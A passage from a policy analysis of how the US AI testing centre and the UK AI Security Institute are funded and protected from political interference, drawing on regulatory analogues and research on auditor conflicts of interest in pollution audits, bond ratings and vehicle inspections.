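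In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?*, Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop (2013) studied whether formal independence made regulators in Western Europe independent in practice. They used data on the appointment of chief executives as a proxy for the agencies' independence from politics. They found that formal independence made an important difference, and that the rule of law and the number of political actors able to block a change also mattered.

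This suggests that a statute would help the centre, because several political actors in the American system can block the repeal of a statute. However, the finding applies only loosely to the centre, which tests models and does not regulate them. A statute could also give it a permanent place in the Commerce Department without any independence from the commerce secretary, and such a statute would barely raise the centre's score on Gilardi's index.

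Stronger protection could also make the choice of director more political. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, studied more than 700 senior appointments in Western Europe and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get posts at agencies with more formal independence. A government has more reason to appoint a loyal head if it cannot easily control the agency afterwards. Burns's removal suggests that the White House already cares who runs the centre, and it might put more weight on a candidate's loyalty if the director were hard to dismiss.

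### What Congress could write into law

The main remedy before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's existing role into law and modestly increase its funding. It would also require a study of whether the centre needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST, either to join another Commerce Department office or to become a separate agency within the department. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do similar work to what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better". More stability might also help it attract staff.

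The last known action on the bill was in the last week of June 2026, when the House science committee debated and amended it. In December, supporters have only a few weeks left to get it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it hasn't passed by then, it lapses and they have to start again.

The Future of AI Innovation Act would have authorised the original institute by law and directed it to develop voluntary standards and tests. The Senate commerce committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. If it had passed, Lutnick would probably have needed Congress's help to change the institute's basic tasks in June 2025.

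A third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would go further by moving the centre out of NIST and having it license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had not introduced the bill by July. Most Democrats objected to how broadly it would override state AI laws, so the two representatives have tried to pass parts of it separately.

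A law that only made the centre permanent would make it much harder for a commerce secretary to abolish it by announcement, but would have prevented few of the events of 2026. Keeping Burns in office would also have required a protected term for the director, and the Supreme Court has narrowed such protections for some agency heads since 2020. The president could still ask the NSA to do similar tests, leave the director's post empty or have his staff speak informally to the centre's officials.

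A statute could require the centre to publish its assessments, but an administration can weaken such a duty, as the case of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office shows. The law requires the office, called Operational Test and Evaluation, to post its annual reports to Congress online. But it removed its public reports from its website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%.

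A department official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Gabe Murphy of the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense found it "suspicious" that officials had gutted the office before proposing a huge increase in military spending. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth to demand answers, but both are Democrats in the minority, and their letter cannot force the department to put the reports back online.

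The Pentagon's reason would apply at least as easily to a report on how well an AI model can hack. To be useful, a duty on the centre to publish would therefore need a narrow exception for sensitive details, a deadline, and a requirement to send Congress the full report whenever officials withhold part of it. Congress could also make some of the Commerce Department's money conditional on compliance, which would give the department a stronger reason to publish than a letter from the opposition does.

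## Money from the state through annual budgets, levies and user fees

Congress can use its control of money to make a department obey, but also to weaken a body it dislikes. How easily it can weaken a body depends on where that body's money comes from. An appropriation is money that a legislature grants to a public body, usually one year at a time. A levy is a compulsory charge on all firms in an industry to fund the industry's overseer. A user fee is what a firm pays an overseer for a particular service, such as reviewing an application. The bodies below rely on one of these or a close variation.

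| Body | Main income | Who sets the amount | Who can stop it | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US AI testing centre | Appropriation | Congress, after a request from the president | Congress or the president | Every year |
| UK AI Security Institute | Share of a department's budget | The Treasury and the science department | The same two | Every few years, with changes in between |
| US audit regulator (PCAOB) | Levy on listed companies and brokers | Its board, with approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC, or Congress by new law | Every year |
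| US consumer finance bureau (CFPB) | Transfers from the central bank | Its director, up to a legal cap | Its director, or Congress by new law | Every quarter |
| US drug reviewers (FDA) | User fees plus an appropriation | The agency and industry negotiate, then Congress legislates | Congress, by letting the fee law lapse | Every five years |

### The American centre's appropriation

Each year the president sends Congress a budget request. Subcommittees in each chamber write spending bills that cover the Commerce Department, the two chambers agree on a single text, and the president signs it. The US testing centre therefore needs the support of a few legislators, the White House budget office and its parent agency, NIST.

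The budget process often runs late. Fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025, but the House did not pass the relevant bill until 8 January 2026, and the Senate until 15 January, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026). Until a bill passes, agencies usually run on a stopgap law at roughly the previous year's rate, which makes it hard to start new work. The next year's bill was also late, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its version on 12 November 2026, six weeks into the new fiscal year.

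Congress granted the centre up to $10m for 2026, out of $55m for all of NIST's AI research, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10m in each of the previous two years. The 2026 funding bill also barred agencies from ending a programme, or cutting its staff or funding by more than 5%, without approval from Congress. This gives the centre some protection from its own department, as long as somebody in Congress is willing to enforce it.

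For 2027 the White House asked for much more for NIST's AI work, $27m, with 34 new staff. But it also asked Congress to cut NIST's overall budget from $1,847m to $854m, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About two-thirds of that cut comes from dropping one-off projects that Congress added in 2026. Compared with 2025, the cut is smaller, at 26%. Congress may not agree to it, since it has largely ignored earlier proposals to cut NIST, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*.

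The White House requested the extra money in April 2026, and about $5m of it was partly for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. About two months later, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing them, so funding for publication evidently doesn't guarantee that evaluations are published.

A law that authorises spending does not provide the money either. The House bill to give the centre a statutory basis, which the science committee approved unanimously in June, authorises $20m a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need close to $100m and offered an amendment to that effect, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right figure. Whatever figure the law sets, appropriators would still have to grant the money every year and could grant less.

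AI companies are among those asking for a bigger budget for the centre. Universities, campaign groups and several software companies signed a letter to the appropriators from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). OpenAI has separately urged policymakers to give the centre more money, according to ABC News. There is no sign that OpenAI got anything in return.

### What the American centre might need

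The centre also had a $10m loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from a government fund for updating agencies' technology. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds half of the loan to the appropriation and puts the centre's 2026 operating budget at $15m. The loan period ended in September, so the centre's budget is probably back to about $10m until Congress passes a new one.

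IFP estimated the centre's budget by listing the tasks the administration had given it and working out how many staff each would need. It assumed about $350,000 a year per employee, including overheads, then added contracts and computing. A limited centre that could run only basic tests and set baseline standards would cost $26m a year, close to the White House's request for 2027. A centre that could do everything on the list would cost $84m a year, including $24.6m for developing evaluations and standards, the largest item, and $13.7m for running evaluations and monitoring the field.

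These figures are informed guesses from IFP, which wants the budget to grow and signed the letter to the appropriators. IFP also checked its staffing estimates against those of the British institute, so the similarity between $84m and the British budget does not confirm the estimate. The allowance for computing, 8% of staff and overhead costs, could be too low if developers stopped giving the centre free use of their models. Even so, the centre almost certainly has too little money for its formal tasks. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", partly because the experts it needs can earn more in the private sector.

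If Congress does not act, the Commerce Department could move money from NIST's main research account, about 70% of which is flexible, according to IFP. That would be harder if Congress accepted proposed cuts that would shrink the account by more than 40%. Other agencies could buy evaluations from the centre. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work. This would make the centre less dependent on Congress, but some of the new money could come from the industry whose models it tests.

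### The British institute's plan

The Treasury sets departmental budgets for several years at a time in a spending review. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) fixed day-to-day budgets until 2028–29 and capital budgets until 2029–30. It included £240m for the AI Security Institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

The institute's parent department divided this into £60m a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66m in 2025/26 (DSIT, 2025). It said this was enough to maintain current operations. With 2% annual inflation, though, £60m in 2029/30 would buy about 16% less than £66m did in 2025/26.

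Parliament votes each year on the department's total spending but does not decide the institute's share, and the House of Commons has not refused a department's spending request since 1919. The institute mainly has to satisfy the technology secretary and the Treasury. This means it answers to fewer people than the American centre and has more time between big decisions, but fewer people could rescue it.

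DSIT calls the figures in its four-year plan a guide and says it may move money between years and away from work that does not deliver the expected results. A minister could therefore cut the institute's budget partway through the plan without a new law.

So far the flexibility has helped the institute. In October 2026, Chancellor John Healey promised it an additional £120m, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over how many years. If spread evenly over the last three years of the plan, the money would raise the institute's annual budget from £60m to £100m. The industry association techUK, which had asked for an increase, called the extra money "a welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

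### Six times or eight times

Comparisons of the two budgets vary because people choose different years and some leave out the American loan. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120m to $161m, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the main combinations are as follows.

| British figure | American figure | British budget as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
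| £66m (2025/26), or $89m | $15m with the loan | 5.9 |
| £60m (2026/27), or $81m | $15m with the loan | 5.4 |
| £66m (2025/26), or $89m | $10m without the loan | 8.9 |
| £60m (2026/27), or $81m | $10m without the loan | 8.1 |

"About six times" fairly describes the ratio of British to American funding in 2025/26, when the American centre still had its loan. In November 2026, ABC News put American funding at about one-eighth of British funding, which fits a comparison of the current British plan with the American appropriation alone. Readers can also get a figure near six by mistake, because Mint's *AI oversight* sets "about £66 million" next to "just $10 million", which gives 6.6 if the pounds aren't converted to dollars.

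Some comparisons of British and American funding are less useful. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished by the Indian Express, compares £360m of British backing with about $10m for the American centre this year. The British figure must cover several years, so the ratio of 48 between them, after currency conversion, would be misleading. IFP says the United States would have to spend $850m a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. Calculated from British public spending of nearly £1.4 trillion a year and American federal spending of about $7 trillion, the figure is roughly $340m. IFP may have used a narrower measure of government spending.

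The gap between the two budgets will grow if Congress keeps the centre at $10m and the British institute receives its extra money soon. Neither budget measures how good the tests are. The figures also exclude spending by other American agencies, which now do part of the government's testing.

### Closing a body by ending its budget

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but did not repeal its founding law. The office employed about 140 full-time staff, cost about $22m a year and published some 750 reports in all, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Its governing board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from both chambers, which was supposed to protect it from party politics.

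Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. The Office of Technology Assessment accounted for only about 1% of that spending, but it was easy to cut because closing it would not affect any programme that served the public. Some members also found its reports too slow to help with decisions. House members from both parties tried to save a smaller version in the summer of 1995, but the final spending bill provided money only for shutting the office down, and it closed that September.

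Because the law still stands, Congress could restart the office with a single line in a spending bill. House appropriators proposed $6m for this in 2019, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Even with the money, the office would have had to start almost from nothing after 24 years without staff.

Even with a statute, the American AI centre could end the same way. Closing it quietly might be harder now that AI safety is a prominent political issue, but legislators could avoid an open vote on closure by not raising the centre's budget as the cost of hiring AI experts rose.

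### A levy on listed companies

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies on American stock markets. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden huge debts while its auditor approved its accounts. Congress funded it through a levy so that it would not need an annual appropriation.

The board draws up a budget each year, about $400m in 2025, and the SEC approves it. The board then charges most of the cost to listed companies, in proportion to their market value, and a smaller part to securities brokers. An auditor may not give a company's accounts a clean opinion while the company's share of the levy is overdue, so companies can hardly refuse to pay. Audit firms pay only modest fees, so the money comes mainly from companies that the board does not inspect, although many of them would like audits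 to be cheap and undemanding. Fines go to scholarships for accounting students, so punishing more firms does not increase the board's budget.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill under a special procedure that needs only a simple majority. In June, the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, judged that abolishing the board this way broke a rule against provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. The Senate dropped the provision, and the board survived.

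The levy did not directly save the board, though it may have helped a little, because closing a body that companies pay for is hard to present as a saving for taxpayers. But a bill that needed only a simple majority came close to abolishing the board, and supporters of abolition could try again through an ordinary law if they had 60 votes in the Senate.

The levy also did not protect the board's leaders. The Supreme Court decided in 2010 that the SEC could dismiss board members at will. A Democratic-led SEC removed the board's chair in 2021. In 2025 the new Republican SEC chair, Paul Atkins, asked the board's next chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she left that July. The SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members in January 2026, and the board's budget for that year was about 9% smaller. The board still operates and has a steady source of income. A levy-funded AI body would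 have the same weakness if the government kept the power to appoint and dismiss its head.

### Money from the central bank

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders, had even stronger protection for its funding on paper. Under a 2010 law, its director tells the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, how much the bureau needs, and the Fed transfers the money. The law originally capped the annual total at 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating costs, adjusted for inflation. The bureau therefore did not have to ask Congress or the financial industry for its basic funding.

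Lenders argued that this broke the constitutional rule that public money can be spent only under an appropriation. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the argument 7–2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that specifies a source of money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it. Congress did not have to vote on the sum every year.

The bureau's funding was lawful, but its director still had to request it. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the director at will, so a president could put an opponent of the bureau in charge of its funding requests. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, requested no money for the next quarter and ordered staff to stop most work. The administration later tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's 1,700 employees. An earlier acting director, Mick Mulvaney, had also requested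 no money for one quarter in 2018, when he ran the bureau from its reserves.

Congress then cut the bureau's cap from 12% to 6.5% in July 2025. Senate Republicans had first proposed zero, but the parliamentarian ruled this out, as she had ruled out abolishing the audit regulator. An agency that doesn't need an annual vote for its funding can still lose it if legislators change the law.

Courts did more to keep the bureau open. In March 2025 a federal judge, Amy Berman Jackson, ordered the administration not to dismantle it while its staff union's lawsuit continued. An appeals panel overturned her order two to one in August, but the full appeals court set that decision aside in December and reheard the case in February 2026. The Justice Department also argued that the Fed could not pay the bureau, because the law allowed payments only from the Fed's "combined earnings" and the Fed was making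 losses. Jackson rejected that argument. In January 2026 Vought requested $145m, so money was still reaching the bureau, though its funding cap was much lower and its leaders wanted to shrink it.

Protected income had shielded the bureau from House Republicans, who had tried for more than ten years to bring it under annual appropriations. It also made the court's task easier, because the money was legally available and the judge only had to require the bureau's leaders to ask for it. No judge could have done the same for the Office of Technology Assessment, since only Congress can appropriate money. But neither protected income nor the court's order could make the bureau an active regulator when the president wanted it to do less.

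### Fees for reviewing drugs

Until 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale in the United States, paid for its reviews with money appropriated by Congress. Companies and patients, including people with AIDS, complained that decisions took too long. Congress then allowed the agency to charge drug companies, on condition that it hired more reviewers and met targets for faster decisions.

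The fee law must be renewed every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with industry representatives over how much it will collect and what it will do in return. It also consults patients and the public, then sends the resulting agreement to Congress. Congress can change the agreement but has little time to write a new one before the old law expires, and a lapse could force the agency to lay off reviewers. The industry has a strong position in these talks even though no company can choose a different regulator. The current law expires in September 2027, and the next agreement is due in Congress in January.

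A company applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval of a new drug with clinical data paid about $4.7m in fiscal 2026. The FDA keeps the fee whether or not it approves the drug, which removes the most obvious financial incentive to approve it. Since 2017, application fees have supplied only about a fifth of planned fee revenue. The rest comes from annual charges on approved prescription drugs, which make the system partly a levy and keep the FDA's income steadier when few companies apply. The FDA can collect these fees only if Congress keeps its ordinary appropriation above a minimum, so companies cannot become its only source of funding.

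Researchers worried about the speed targets. The agency generally had to decide on 90% of standard applications within 12 months, later 10, and on urgent ones within six. After the fee law took effect, approvals began to bunch just before the deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the agency's most serious.

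Both estimates were very uncertain because few drugs had such problems. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could have been anywhere from small to very large. FDA staff replied that some dates and classifications in the data were wrong, and that the link was not statistically significant in the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and said the pattern was still real.

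Another possible explanation is that difficult applications take longer, and some drugs might have reached the deadline because they were risky in the first place. This could explain some of the later safety problems, but it does not easily explain why approvals bunched at the deadline only after 1992. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the agency's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines had cut short discussion late in the review. The link between deadlines and safety problems is therefore more credible than it was in 2008, though its size is still unclear.

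Even if the deadlines caused some harm, the fees may have done more good overall. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs took at most about 56,000. These estimates rest on many assumptions, but delaying approval of a good medicine clearly harms patients. Delaying an AI model would also deprive people of its benefits, but those who could keep using the previous model would usually lose much less than patients waiting for a treatment.

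Industry money also affected which work the agency could do. For the first ten years, it could not spend the fees on watching for safety problems after approval. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2002 and went further in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Companies were paying for quicker decisions and gained much less from a search for problems in drugs they were already selling. A fee-funded AI tester could similarly have plenty of money for checks before release and very little for monitoring afterwards.

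### Why a levy is not just a large fee

A large firm can reduce an overseer's income by postponing reviews if the overseer charges for each one, but not if a levy proportional to market share funds it. Suppose an overseer costs $60m a year, and the largest of the five firms that pay for it has 40% of the market. Under the levy, that firm pays $24m whether or not the overseer criticises it. Suppose the overseer instead charges $2m for each of 30 reviews, 12 of which come from the largest firm. If that firm postpones half of its reviews, the overseer loses $12m, a fifth of its income.

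An overseer funded by user fees would have more money when it had more models to test, while one funded by a fixed levy or appropriation might have to test each model less thoroughly. But fees also reward the overseer for completing more reviews, which may tempt it to shorten each one. The firms that pay a levy all want it to be small, and they can lobby together for a weaker overseer more easily than the general public can lobby for a stronger one.

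A levy works only if firms cannot escape it by choosing another overseer. The US Office of Thrift Supervision charged the savings banks it supervised, but a bank could switch regulators by changing its legal form. A Senate investigation in 2011 found that one bank, Washington Mutual, had supplied up to 15% of the office's income. Examiners recorded hundreds of serious problems at the bank over five years, yet the office took almost no formal action before the bank failed in 2008. Congress abolished the office in 2010. We cannot tell how much of the leniency was due to money and how much to a general belief at the time that banks could regulate themselves.

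This problem would be much worse in AI, because the British and American institutes cannot require developers to submit models. The FDA can charge large fees without losing customers because nobody may sell a new drug without its approval. If an AI institute charged for testing today, a developer that disliked the price or the findings could decline the next test, much like a company that picks and pays its own auditor. Public budgets at least prevent such a developer from cutting off the institutes' income.

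Publicly funded bodies can still depend on industry. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from the institute, will get £100m from the government and up to £200m in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury. The credits cost the companies much less to provide than their list price. But if a company stops offering them, the lab may find them hard to replace, and the Treasury would have to decide whether to pay for the same work in cash.

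## What happens when the inspected company picks and pays its auditor

Most auditors are chosen and paid by the companies they inspect, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the customer. Listed companies hire the accountants who check their books, borrowers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and many drivers choose the garage that tests their car's exhaust. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. There were exceptions, such as English local councils, whose auditors were appointed by the Audit Commission at the time.

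### When a false report pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem and has to decide whether to report it. A false favourable report pays if the business that honesty would cost is worth more than the expected punishment for lying:

d × (g − b) × V > q × P

V is what the client is worth to the auditor. The client stays for another year with probability g after a good report and b after a bad one. A dollar earned next year is worth d today. The chance that somebody detects the false report is q, and P is the penalty, which includes fines, lawsuits and the loss of other clients.

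A hypothetical auditor makes a margin of $200,000 a year from one client and values next year's dollar at 90 cents. The client stays 95% of the time after a good report and 50% of the time after a bad one. If every report is good, the client is worth $200,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about $1.38m, to the auditor. A single bad report costs the auditor an expected 0.9 × 0.45 × $1.38m, or about $0.56m, nearly three years' margin.

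With a 2% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed about $28m to make honesty the better choice. That is 140 times what the auditor earns from this client in a year. Many small firms could not pay it, and a larger fine does not deter a firm that a smaller one would already bankrupt. Raising the chance of detection to 20% lowers the necessary penalty to about $2.8m.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed for honesty to pay | Other clients the auditor must stand to lose |
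| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $27.9m | 21 |
| 5% | $11.2m | 9 |
| 10% | $5.6m | 5 |
| 20% | $2.8m | 3 |

The last column assumes that the only penalty is losing all the auditor's other clients, each worth as much as this one. Even a low detection rate could therefore deter a firm with hundreds of clients, but deterring a firm with four clients would require a rate of at least 13.5%.

If someone other than the company assigns the auditor at random each year, the auditor's report doesn't affect who hires it next. Then g equals b, the left side of the inequality is zero, and this temptation disappears. But a client can still offer a bribe, and an auditor can still save money by inventing the readings instead of taking them.

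The inequality also applies only to deliberate lies. Duflo and colleagues mention an argument from Max Bazerman and his co-authors that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, however hard they try. Penalties would do little to reduce a bias that auditors do not notice.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

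The safeguards did not work well. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but one at a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues before their study that the audits were unreliable.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. They randomly selected 233 plants to follow new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

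Under the new rules, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

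Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors of those plants had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. These back-checks made it possible to compare how truthful the audits were in each group.

| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
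| Auditors' average reading relative to the back-check, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Auditors seem to have preferred figures just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), perhaps because a plant that looked extremely clean would have attracted attention.

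About 30% of plants in each group did not file a report, and these may have been unusually heavy polluters. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the missing reports, their estimate of the drop in false reports fell from 23 percentage points to 19, which is still a large improvement.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant that had not hired it. This is probably the most important result for anyone designing an audit system, because it means that the new incentives made fairly ordinary auditors much more truthful, rather than simply attracting more honest ones.

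In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

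The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator punished extreme violations far more often than small ones. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants slightly over the limit. Truthful audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

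### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depended on each other. If nobody checked their work, auditors could have taken a higher fee without doing more. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have competed to be known as lenient. An auditor assigned at random could still have skipped the measurements if the fee did not cover them.

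The effect of the bonus is slightly easier to isolate because the bonus began a year later. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling gradually as plants got cleaner, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed that year could explain the jump.

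Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also had their own effect. Audit firms reported more accurately for their plants under the old rules after one of those plants had a surprise back-check. Higher income alone does not seem to have made auditors honest, since firms that earned extra under the new rules kept misreporting for the plants that hired them directly.

Research funds, not the plants, financed the pool, so the experiment did not test whether industry would accept a compulsory charge. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They estimate the reform's costs at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

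### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, with issuers paying Moody's and investors paying S&P.

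*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) tested whether the source of payment affected ratings by comparing S&P with Moody's, which began charging issuers earlier. While investors were still paying S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy is unlikely to explain this, because it should have affected both agencies.

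In an earlier summary of this work under the same title, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average increase at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The increase reduced the interest on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had weaker credit, and so had more to gain from a better rating. This fits a conflict of interest better than a general improvement in information. Still, the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, because S&P might have been too strict before 1974, or issuers might have given it better information once they were customers.

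The increase was modest compared with the false reports in Gujarat. Investors could compare S&P's rating with Moody's, and both agencies would look foolish if highly rated bonds defaulted. Ratings may be easier to inflate for products that few people understand. Duflo and colleagues cite research on bundles of repackaged loans from before the 2008 financial crisis. It found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged the risk more accurately than the team that dealt with customers.

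Charging a report's readers instead of the inspected company would not remove every conflict of interest. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors are biased towards the positions those investors already hold. The bias was smaller for companies with more sophisticated investors, who were presumably better at noticing it.

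### Garages that want their customers back

Car inspections show what happens when customers care about passing and hardly at all about the accuracy of the test. California drivers need a certificate every two years showing that their car meets emission limits. They get it from private garages, most of which can also repair the cars that fail, so a garage could make money by failing too many cars. *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) found that customers were generally able to give garages a reason to help them pass.

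*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) reports that inspectors at private garages failed about 20% of cars, while state officials failed about 40% of similar cars that they stopped at random. Garages may not be responsible for the whole difference, because drivers can prepare for a booked inspection but not for a roadside one.

Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a garage about $47 a month in inspection profits. Dealers showed no leniency when they inspected newer cars whose repairs were covered by a warranty, probably because the driver then had little to lose from a failed test.

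New York State fixes the price of a vehicle emissions inspection, so garages compete in other ways. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities and found higher pass rates where more competitors were nearby. New garages, which had few regular customers, were especially likely to be lenient under competition. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition. Competition also had a stronger effect on results for older cars, whose exhaust test is easier to manipulate than the computer-based test for newer ones.

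New York's tightening of its emissions limits gives more direct evidence of manipulation. According to *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (2012), more than half of the cars that should have been newly at risk of failing passed immediately, before real repairs could have been made.

Competition had only a small measured effect in these American studies. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, calculate that another garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate in New York by less than 0.1 percentage points, from about 93%. They argue that one more garage made little difference because both states already had so many.

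Chile is a better place to test this, because about half of its local inspection markets have a single operator and the government decides when to let in another. Barahona and colleagues studied more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a competitor arrived, the emissions pass rate at existing stations rose from 90% to about 95%, so they failed about half as many cars as before. The effect was largest where the existing station had been a monopoly. It began about six months before the competitor opened, apparently because stations wanted a reputation for easy tests before customers had an alternative.

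Barahona and colleagues also found that air pollution rose by about 20% in places where a competitor entered. That seems like a large increase for a five-point change in the pass rate, so it deserves some caution. The change in pass rates is more convincing because they could compare the same cars and stations before and after the competitor entered.

Drivers in Chile pay for the inspection even when there is only one station. The incentive to mislead therefore seems to come more from the customer's freedom to go elsewhere than from the payment. An inspected company could in principle pay for an honest audit if it had no say in choosing the auditor.

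### Enron and consulting income

In 2000, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned $25m from Enron for auditing it and $27m for consulting and other work. If both kinds of work were equally profitable, the non-audit work roughly doubled Enron's value to Andersen as a client, and so roughly doubled the penalty needed to keep Andersen honest.

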